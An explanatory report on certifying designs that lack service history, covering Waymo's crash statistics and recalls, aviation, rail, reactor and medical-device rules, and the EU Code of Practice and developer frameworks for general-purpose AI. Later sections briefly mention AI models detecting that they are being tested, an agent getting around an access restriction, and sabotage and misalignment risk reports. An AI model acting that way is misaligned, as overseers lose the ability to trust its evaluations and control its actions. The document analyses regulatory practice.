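Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, describe several ways to choose which miles to analyze. One is to count each software version separately. This matches what the developer approved and allows a direct comparison with earlier versions, without old miles masking a decline or an improvement. But many versions would never accumulate enough miles for a useful estimate. Someone also has to decide how large a change makes a new version, and a developer could exploit that choice to escape a bad record or keep a good one.

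The table shows how far a new release would have to drive for the developer to have an 80% chance of noticing that it is worse than its predecessor. It assumes that the predecessor's rate is known exactly, that the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the fleet drives 4 million miles a week.

| True increase in the crash rate | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
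| 20% | 246 million miles (61 weeks) | 15 billion miles (72 years) |
| 50% | 43 million miles (11 weeks) | 2.6 billion miles (12.5 years) |
| 100% | 12 million miles (3 weeks) | 730 million miles (3.5 years) |

Counting crashes by version can therefore detect a release that doubles the number of injury crashes, but only after about 16 have happened instead of 8. It can't detect a moderate increase before the next release. It is almost useless for serious injuries at the current fleet size.

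Using all miles ever driven gives the most precise estimate, but each new release affects the total less than the one before. A *rolling window*, which keeps only the most recent miles, follows changes more closely. Scanlon and colleagues also mention keeping the whole record but giving recent miles more weight. This works like a power prior in which α falls with age. If the weight of a mile halves every six months and the fleet stays the same size, even an endless record counts as only about 150 million current miles, which is plenty for studying injuries but too few for Kalra and Paddock's test of deaths.

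The analyst has to choose the window before looking at the results, or they could easily pick the one that makes the current release look best. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing results for several windows. The worst-case methods for an improved version also let the analyst use miles from earlier releases without treating them as if the new release had driven them.

A sensible compromise is to restart the count only for the failures that a change could affect. An update to how a car responds to school buses is little reason to discard its record on highway merging. But the developer has to show that the change is that limited, which is difficult after retraining a network that influences all of the car's driving.

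### A failure that continued after an update

American law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, even if the repair is a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes a defect in how Waymo cars responded to school buses. In some circumstances, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm would set off again too early.

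The recall covered 3,067 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, and all of them had the new software by November 17, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the December recall and that the district had documented 23 by January 23, when federal accident investigators opened a case.

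Of the first 19 violations, 14 came before Waymo's assurance and 5 after it. These counts don't show whether the updates helped, because that depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. If they met as many after the assurance as before, the failure rate fell by almost two-thirds, but if they met only about a third as many, it was unchanged. Total mileage can't replace a count of these encounters, because most miles involve no school bus.

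The updates didn't eliminate the failure. Restarting the count at zero after each update would have treated every repair as a success until new violations appeared. A better test would count encounters without a failure. Waymo would need about 3,000 of them, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than once in 1,000 encounters. Some could take place on a test track. Waymo's criteria already allow it to measure compliance with road rules per encounter.

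The case also shows that crash statistics can miss traffic violations. Federal crash reports would leave out an illegal pass without a collision, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes held at 82% while the violations continued. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, so the probability of detection depended on equipment that Waymo didn't control and that many districts may not have.

Waymo handled a later defect by limiting its cars' exposure to flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. By April 20, 2026, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its operation, while a permanent remedy was still in development, as NHTSA noted in its acknowledgment. Fewer flood incidents after that date would show that the limits worked, but not that the software had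 become better at recognizing floods. When Waymo lifts the limits, the record from the restricted period will be of little use for predicting how the cars perform in the new conditions.

### Reporting rules

The main source of public crash data in the United States is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in 2025. It requires ADS operators to report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and many crashes with minor damage. NHTSA publishes the reports.

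The order doesn't require operators to report mileage, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate crash rates. Scanlon and colleagues urge developers to publish their mileage voluntarily. As of December 2025, they knew of only one developer that had done so in detail, their employer. California does require companies to report miles.

The reports also don't reliably identify releases. The version label on about 99% of the crashes in Jang's data stayed the same through April 2026, even though Waymo updated its software for the school-bus recall during that period. Outsiders therefore can't use the label to compare crashes before and after a particular update. That comparison would require reports to include an identifier for each release and operators to publish mileage under the same identifiers.

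Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless crashes from every company that reported under the order between 2021 and 2024. If intersection crashes fall by more than other types, their share of all crashes falls, but the shares would stay the same if a bad release doubled every type of crash. The study also uses a form of *induced exposure*, in which crashes of one type stand in for the missing mileage. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this suits an ADS, because the system controls all of the driving and would affect nearly every type of crash.

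Many countries outside the United States follow UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates in general, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates and to check whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before installing the update. An identification number links the software on a car to its approval, a link that the American crash data lack.

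The UN's forum for vehicle rules has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a target date of June 2026. Its approach combines a safety case, tests, monitoring in service, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

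## How regulators certify designs with no service history

Regulators of aircraft, trains, reactors and medical devices also have to approve designs that nobody has used yet. They call a product's record in operation its *service history*. If a design has none, its manufacturer can rely on an earlier product's history or offer other evidence.

### Credit for an earlier product's record

The conditions for claiming credit vary widely.

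| Rules | Similarity required | Amount of use required |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, "proven in use" | Same version, comparable application and environment | 30 million failure-free hours for a mid-level safety function |
| DO-178C, airborne software | Relevant functions, inputs and environment | No fixed amount |
| European rail, reference systems | Similar functions, interfaces and conditions of use | No fixed amount |
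| US medical devices, substantial equivalence | Same intended use, no different safety questions | None |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It normally requires manufacturers to follow a prescribed development process. A part developed differently can still qualify as *proven in use* if it has a long enough operating record.

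The required length of failure-free operation depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, the allowed rate of dangerous failures for a safety function that runs continuously is between one in 10 million hours and one in 1 million hours. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* applies a calculation equivalent to the rule of three to the stricter end of that range, which gives the standard's figure of 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. Ten thousand devices could accumulate those hours in about four months. Reaching 99% confidence would take 46 million hours. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, accepts 70% confidence, so 12 million hours are enough for the same failure rate.

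Past operating hours count only if the old use resembles the new one. The manufacturer has to analyze the effect of any difference in operating environment, such as temperature or the range of inputs. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, including a clearly comparable application, recorded hours of use, records of firmware revisions, and a reporting system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Process Online's *Proven in prior use* counts hours separately for each version of a part, so an updated version would have to build up its own total. Omron adds that a proven-in-use claim can't replace some of the standard's other requirements, such as those on how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

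Analog Devices also warns that the record may understate the failure rate. Redundant equipment can hide failures, users may not report a glitch that disappears by itself, and devices counted as operating may be sitting in storage as spares.

Airborne software normally has to comply with DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept. It allows service history to replace part of the usual evidence but sets no minimum number of hours, so the applicant and the authority agree on one case by case. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, list the conditions in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The applicant must show that

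- it controlled and recorded every change to the software during the period;
- the earlier use exercised the relevant functions and inputs in all operating modes;
- any code that was inactive then will stay inactive in the new aircraft;
- it has corrected every safety-related problem and can explain any rise in problem reports.

For electronic hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, Mutuel and colleagues cite European guidance in which one option was at least two years of use and over a million hours in aircraft and other safety-critical applications. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 per million hours. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 per billion flight hours, which is 3,000 times stricter. So such a record can support other evidence that the part is well designed, but can't show that the part meets the limit.

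Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their decision process for software and hardware end with the applicant discarding the service history. A software developer may have more success carrying over its development process. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* allows this if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software of equal or higher criticality for a certified product.

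In European rail, the applicant can compare a new system with a *reference system* already in service. Under the European Commission regulation (2013), the reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country concerned. An old design that regulators accepted under weaker standards would not qualify. The two systems must also have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environments.

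If the new system deviates from the reference system, the applicant must either show that it is at least as safe, for example with an explicit estimate of the risk, or add safety measures to cover the deviations. According to Mutuel and colleagues, British guidance adds that service history alone is unlikely to be enough for changes to systems that need very low failure rates. These rules may soon change, since RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* mentions a review planned for late 2026, after an updated regulation is released.

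American law requires the least service history. A manufacturer can market most moderate-risk medical devices by showing *substantial equivalence* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. Under section 513(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must have data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The law sets no minimum period of use for the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device.

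Small differences can build up along a chain of devices when each is compared only with the one before it, called its predicate. Suppose each device fails 10% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for the manufacturer's tests to detect. After ten steps, the newest device fails 2.6 times as often as the first, although every comparison looked acceptable. Testing each new device against the first one as well would make the decline easier to see.

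If a new kind of device has no suitable predicate and poses low or moderate risk, its manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a De Novo classification. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence about the device itself.

### Special conditions for novel aircraft

Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, the FAA issues *special conditions* when it finds its standards inadequate because an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature". These must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA's *What is a special condition?* defines one as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. Under the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the manufacturer must meet any special conditions to receive a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design.

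The novel feature has no failure rate yet, so nobody can verify the equivalence by comparing rates. The FAA instead works out how the feature could cause harm and writes requirements to prevent it. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that its design meets those requirements, usually through analysis and tests, and may still use the records of earlier products to do so.

### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

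For decades, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. From 1985, the FAA allowed aircraft-engine combinations that had performed well in service to fly farther from airports. These flights became known as extended operations, or ETOPS. A new aircraft normally had to build a service record on routes closer to airports first.

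Boeing wanted its 777 to fly long ocean routes as soon as it entered service. The FAA wrote special conditions for this, and in May 1995 it approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport. The aircraft carried its first paying passengers the following month.

In 2007 the FAA made the approach available to other manufacturers. Section 25.3 of the FAA's *14 CFR Part 25*, the airworthiness standards for large airliners, covers ETOPS design approvals, and Appendix K contains the methods. A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs 250,000 engine-hours from the worldwide fleet. For routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the fleet may have at most 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. At that rate, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate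 roughly.

Under the *early ETOPS* method, the manufacturer replaces that experience with several kinds of evidence:

1. It reviews relevant problems on its earlier airliners and identifies what it has done to prevent them on the new one.
2. It designs the engines and their supporting systems to avoid shutdowns. If it relies on analysis to show this, the analysis has to aim for the same shutdown rate as the service-experience method.
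3. An engine goes through at least 3,000 simulated flights and three simulated diversions at high power, each as long as the longest diversion the manufacturer wants approved. Engineers then take it apart and inspect it.
4. At least one aircraft makes test flights that include diversions of the maximum length.
5. After approval, the manufacturer reports and resolves problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. For a twin-engine aircraft, it must continue until the shutdown rate is stable and within the limit.

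The limit on single shutdowns is strict because a twin-engine aircraft is in serious danger if both engines stop over an ocean. If each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours on average and failures are independent, the chance that one engine stops during an eight-hour flight and the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 52 million. If engines shut down ten times as often, the chance is 100 times as high, or about 1 in 520,000. Because this risk grows with the square of the shutdown rate, underestimating the rate leads regulators to underestimate the risk of losing both engines by an even larger factor.

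The engine test is too short to show that an engine meets the limit. Even if each of the 3,000 simulated flights counted as five hours of use, the test would total only 15,000 engine-hours. An engine exactly at the limit would have a 74% chance of completing the test without a shutdown. An engine with three times that shutdown rate would still have a 41% chance, so a moderately unreliable engine could easily pass. At ten times the limit, the chance falls to 5%, so the test can catch a very unreliable engine.

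Taking the engine apart gives more information than a pass or fail result, because engineers may find a worn bearing that would have failed a few hundred flights later. Methods for extrapolating to rare AI failures similarly measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

The review of earlier airliners covers only known problems, and a new engine may fail in ways that older ones didn't, so follow-up is important. Twenty 777s that each fly 4,000 hours a year would reach 250,000 engine-hours in about 19 months. By then, engines that shut down three times as often as the limit allows would have had about 15 shutdowns, compared with five at the limit. The manufacturer has to propose a fix for each reportable problem, such as a design change or a different maintenance procedure, so fixes don't have to wait until the overall rate is clearly too high.

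### The estimate for the Boeing 787 battery

The 787 was expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. After one caught fire, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how they had been approved. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA noted in 2006 that makers of phones and electric cars had experienced safety problems with such batteries. In 2007, the FAA issued nine special conditions for the 787's batteries, including a requirement that their design prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

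Boeing required that the 787's battery release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The new battery had no service history, so its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, used the record of about 14,000 of its industrial lithium-ion cells, which had a similar design and manufacturing process. None of those cells had failed. Boeing concluded that a cell in the battery would vent, releasing gas or fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours.

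On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a cell in its battery vented. Regulators grounded the fleet, which had flown less than 52,000 hours in total.

If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours would have been μ = 0.0052. The probability of at least two is

1 − *e*^(−μ)(1 + μ), or approximately μ²/2.

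This comes to about 1 in 74,000. Each 787 has two batteries of this type, so if the estimate was for a single battery, μ doubles and the probability is about 1 in 19,000.

The calculation treats the two events as independent, although a shared cause, such as cold weather, could have made both more likely. But even a single venting in 52,000 hours had only about a 0.5% chance under Boeing's estimate. The number of parts on an aircraft is also unlikely to explain the result, because if Boeing had made 1,000 such estimates, all of them correct, the chance that two events would contradict at least one this strongly would still be only about 1.3%.

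The observed rate was one venting in 26,000 hours, 385 times Boeing's estimate. With only two events, the 95% interval is wide, from about 47 to 1,400 times the estimate.

The 14,000 industrial cells may have been enough to demonstrate the required rate. A 787 battery has eight cells, so for the battery to vent no more than once in 10 million hours, each cell can vent no more than once in 80 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure. The 14,000 cells would reach that total in about two years if they ran continuously.

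The calculation's weak point was its assumption that cells would fail as rarely in an aircraft as they had in their earlier use. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depends more on its mechanical design and manufacturing process than on its materials, and that a different chemistry would change the consequences of a failure rather than its probability. NTSB investigators accepted that the calculation followed industry practice for parts used under similar stresses, but they found no documented comparison of the two uses on points such as charging, discharging and response to changes in altitude. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) called the calculation "probably inappropriate" in a letter to the FAA.

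A small allowance for doubt would have changed the result. Suppose the engineers had been 99% sure that the industrial record applied and had seen a 1% chance that venting would be 100 times as frequent in an aircraft. The expected rate would have doubled to about once in 5 million hours, and the battery would have missed Boeing's requirement. The vague part of a robust mixture prior serves as the same kind of allowance.

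Tests of the new battery had also given some warning. In 2006 a development battery caught fire while charging, and in 2009 another vented during a test of the electrical system. Engineers suspected an internal short circuit both times, although abnormal charging was probably also involved. These failures couldn't be converted into a rate for normal flights, but they were a reason to question an estimate based entirely on cells that had never failed. Boeing's safety assessment was dated September 2009, two months after the second failure.

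Boeing also underestimated how serious a short circuit could be. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a fully charged battery, and the other cells did not vent. Boeing relied on this test to conclude that a short circuit would not spread. But the test used an early version of the battery and did not ground it electrically, although the battery would be grounded in the aircraft. Japanese investigators later repeated the test on three batteries. The failure spread in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

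The draft guidance that Boeing followed recommended extra caution in the analysis or design when an applicant couldn't fully justify important data. After the grounding, Boeing made the design more cautious by insulating the cells from one another, enclosing the battery in stainless steel and adding a duct to carry smoke outside. The enclosure protects the aircraft even if the forecast failure rate is wrong.

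A cell in one of the redesigned batteries vented in January 2014. Japan's aviation regulator, JCAB, found no damage next to the enclosure. According to FlightGlobal, the agency concluded that two of the three layers of protection had worked as intended and that the aircraft had never been at risk.

It is much less clear whether the redesign made ventings rarer. JTSB counted three in less than 250,000 flight hours. Two happened in the first 52,000 hours, before the grounding, and one in the roughly 200,000 hours after it. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of at least two of the three happening before the grounding would still be about 11%.

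### Restrictions on prototype reactors

A new reactor design may also have no close predecessor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed this in 10 CFR 50.43(e), as revised in 2007. The rule applies to designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors licensed before 1997 or that use innovative ways to keep the plant safe.

The applicant can use analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature works. It must also show that the features work together acceptably and that there are enough data to check the computer models used in the safety analysis. Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype plant under a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions. The NRC can then impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, safety features or operation to protect staff and the public during testing.

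A prototype reactor can't directly show that severe accidents are rare enough. By the rule of three, five years without one would only put the rate below 0.6 a year. A common benchmark for reactor core damage is one event in 10,000 reactor-years, a rate 6,000 times lower. The prototype is useful mainly because engineers can compare its temperatures, pressures and responses to faults with their models' predictions. They then use the models to estimate the risk of accidents that the prototype never had.

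Any errors in the models could carry over to the estimated accident rate. Restrictions during testing matter because their benefits don't depend on knowing that rate. A remote site reduces the number of people a serious accident could harm, and a limit on power can reduce the heat the plant must remove after a shutdown.

Since April 29, 2026, developers have also had the option of using a new set of rules called Part 53. The NRC says the rules cover many kinds of reactor technology and make risk assessments an explicit part of licensing. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* also describes a proposed rule that would let applicants use some earlier design authorizations and testing from the Departments of Energy and War. This would give a design some credit for evidence collected outside the NRC's process, although the results may be less relevant if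 the commercial plant is larger or operates differently.

### Planned changes to AI medical devices

Developers of AI medical devices may want to retrain a model soon after the FDA has cleared it. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

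FDA guidance on AI devices divides a plan for changing a device into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part covers the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must achieve and the procedure for releasing it.

It also matters which version each update is compared with. Suppose an AI tool finds 95% of strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows each update to find up to one percentage point fewer than the previous version. Five updates could lower the detection rate to 90% without violating the plan. If the manufacturer had to compare every update with the version the FDA cleared, the total decline could not exceed one point.

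The test set also has to be large enough to detect a small decline. With 1,000 scans of stroke patients, the 95% range around a measured detection rate of 95% is about 1.4 percentage points each way, so a one-point decline could be missed. About 7,300 scans would narrow the range to half a point each way. The manufacturer could need fewer if it runs both versions on the same scans, because they would make many of the same errors.

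Section 515C also prevents changes made under these plans from building up through successive equivalence claims. A manufacturer can use another device as a predicate only in the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not in versions later changed under its plan, which the FDA hasn't individually reviewed.

These plans suit changes whose effects a manufacturer can specify and test in advance, such as making a stroke detector work with a new scanner. The manufacturer can't use one to turn the detector into a tool that recommends treatment, because that would be a new intended use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so it would be much harder to list the possible effects of retraining it and set a test for each.

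### What replaces the missing history

The regimes rely on four main substitutes for service history, and some cope better than others with a design that keeps changing.

| Substitute | Example | If the design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Steel enclosure around the 787 battery | Still works if failures stay within what it can withstand |
| Testing | 3,000 simulated flights with a new engine | Results may no longer apply |
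| Restricted use | Extra limits on a prototype reactor | Still reduces harm, but the limits may need adjusting |
| Monitoring | Reports on the first 250,000 engine-hours | Can continue, but earlier data may no longer apply |

Test evidence depends most on the design staying fixed. The simulated flights cover only the engine that was tested, and a redesigned turbine blade could introduce a failure that those flights could not have revealed. The manufacturer then has to repeat the affected tests or show that the change can't alter their results. Credit for an earlier product's record has the same limitation, which is why the rules on airborne software put so much emphasis on configuration changes.

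A predetermined change control plan makes it easier to test a model that changes, because it sets the tests in advance and applies them anew to each version. This works only if the tests remain suitable for the new version and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Monitoring can continue as a design changes, but frequent updates leave little data on each version, as with self-driving cars. The 250,000 engine-hours in the ETOPS rules are informative because airlines fly the same approved combination of aircraft and engine for years, and the manufacturer must justify changes to it.

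Margins and restrictions depend less on the design staying the same, because they limit the damage from a failure whatever its cause. The 787's battery enclosure would contain a venting cell whether cold weather or a manufacturing defect made it vent, but it might not contain a battery that stored twice as much energy. Similarly, a developer that denies an AI agent access to customer databases doesn't have to know how often the agent would delete one, but a more capable agent might find a way around the restriction.

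Monitoring is also suitable only where people can tolerate the first few failures. Most engine shutdowns end with a safe landing on the other engine, so the FAA can let a fleet into service and learn from the shutdowns that occur. If the first failure could kill hundreds of people, regulators have to impose the margin or restriction before the design enters service.

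## Evidence from earlier models in the rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union lets AI developers rely on an earlier model much as American law lets makers of medical devices rely on an earlier device. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. The *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to fulfill these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show compliance by following the code. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on earlier models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

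### The EU's test for a similarly safe model

A signatory has fewer duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The signatory must show this separately for each systemic risk. Four of these risks apply to every signatory: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

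A model qualifies as a reference for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the developer's report on it.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
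- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference:

1. The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the new model would cause the harm.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks, both of general capabilities and of those relevant to the risk, are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores.
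3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be reasonably foreseen to raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk. It also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

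The Code gives no number for a negligible margin, and the choice greatly affects the result. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model and the developer runs 20 independent benchmarks. With no margin, the new model has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring at or below the reference model on all 20. With a margin of one standard error of the difference in scores, the chance of staying within it on all 20 is 3%, and with two standard errors it is 63%.

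But a margin that allows equal models to pass can also hide a real improvement. If both models score about 70% on a benchmark of 500 questions, two standard errors of the difference between their scores are 5.8 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 17,000 questions, or fewer if both models answered the same questions.

Small gains could also build up from model to model. A similarly safe model still goes through a risk assessment, and its developer still reports on it, so it seems able to serve as the reference for the next model. This would allow the same kind of drift as in a long chain of medical devices.

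### Which duties it relaxes

| Duty | Ordinary model with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Required, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
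| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The developer must still assess the new model before release, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining why both models meet their conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. A serious incident with one model could therefore create new duties for the developer of every model that relied on it.

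*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with three Anthropic models of different sizes that were trained together. If the developer shows that the largest, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet, it doesn't have to repeat everything for Sonnet.

The clause is much less useful for a new generation, which developers usually release because it scores higher than the last one. The second test includes general capabilities, so a clearly stronger model fails it for all four risks. A model with mixed results can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model, known as Model 2, that was better than its Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. To treat such a model as similarly safe, a developer would have to argue that each gain was too minor to raise the risk.

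A lower score doesn't guarantee a safer model either. A smaller model may be easier to trick into helping an attacker, or more likely to take a harmful shortcut. The third test covers such tendencies only if the developer knows about them or has other reason to suspect a higher risk. Most of the failure rates that OpenAI tracked rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and ordinary capability benchmarks would not have shown which ones.

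### How the EU uses incident records

A signatory must do a new assessment for a stronger model rather than rely on the predecessor's, but it must also use evidence from earlier models. When it identifies risks, it must consider information about similar models from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses. It must also gather information that isn't specific to one model, which the Code says could come from sources such as historical incident data and incident databases.

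The signatory then has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate", so a signatory can comply without calculating a failure rate or explaining how much weight it gave its earlier models. OpenAI's published forecasts of misbehavior rates are more specific than this part of the Code requires.

After release, the signatory has to watch for evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs, and monitoring of public forums and known malware. The rules don't require a signatory to measure how much its model is used, so it could collect many incidents and still not know how often the model fails.

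When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code doesn't say how to calculate this margin, but one way is to base it on how far earlier forecasts missed. The simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 typically missed by a factor of 2.4, or 0.87 on the natural log scale. Suppose a developer will accept at most 20 failures per million conversations and wants to be 95% sure of staying below that. If its forecast errors are normally distributed on the log scale and are as often too high as too low, its forecast has to be at most 20 ÷ *e*^(1.645 × 0.87), or 4.8 per million.

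No one can calculate such a factor for catastrophes that have never happened, but a developer could score the intermediate predictions in its risk assessments. For example, signatories already have to divide each main risk into tiers based on capabilities and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer could compare its past estimates with the dates on which its models crossed each tier to learn whether it tends to expect new capabilities too late.

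### Changes that trigger a new assessment

A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include

- a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or which tools it can use, including changes from further training or from letting it compute for longer;
- a material change in how people use it;
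- a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved a similar model rather than this one;
- evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real use.

If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, if a developer gives a chat model the ability to run code, earlier tests of the information the model can give about pathogens may still apply, but earlier tests of cyberattacks probably don't. The developer must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail, which makes it harder to explain away a warning sign later.

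California's SB 53 has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how large a modification has to be, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it.

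California's SB 53 defines how to count the computing used for a model that builds on an earlier one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training the developer applies to a preceding model. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original model and 2 × 10²⁵ for later training, the result is a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's safe reference model.

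Developers' own frameworks set other triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release, and any significant change in how it deploys an existing model that means earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Minor updates and smaller models trained from larger ones are covered only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. OpenAI can therefore reuse an earlier assessment for a minor update, but it needs to run at least some tests to find out whether capabilities have increased.

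Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would conduct a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. It now publishes periodic risk reports instead, each covering several models. The August 2026 report covers models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2 but not Opus 5, which came out later. A fixed date makes clear which models a conclusion applies to, but a new model can appear soon afterwards.

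The frameworks also differ in what happens if the new assessment is unfavorable. Signatories of the EU's Code commit to proceeding with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the criticism that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

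### How Anthropic carries conclusions forward

In 2025 Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It explicitly argued that the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research covered Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model, a limit similar to the EU's second test. METR (2026) reviewed the section on those risks and found that the original version didn't adequately support its conclusion.

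Anthropic soon raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses earlier models as evidence about new ones. One of its claims is that the new models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. It supports this with four arguments:

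| Basis of the argument | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
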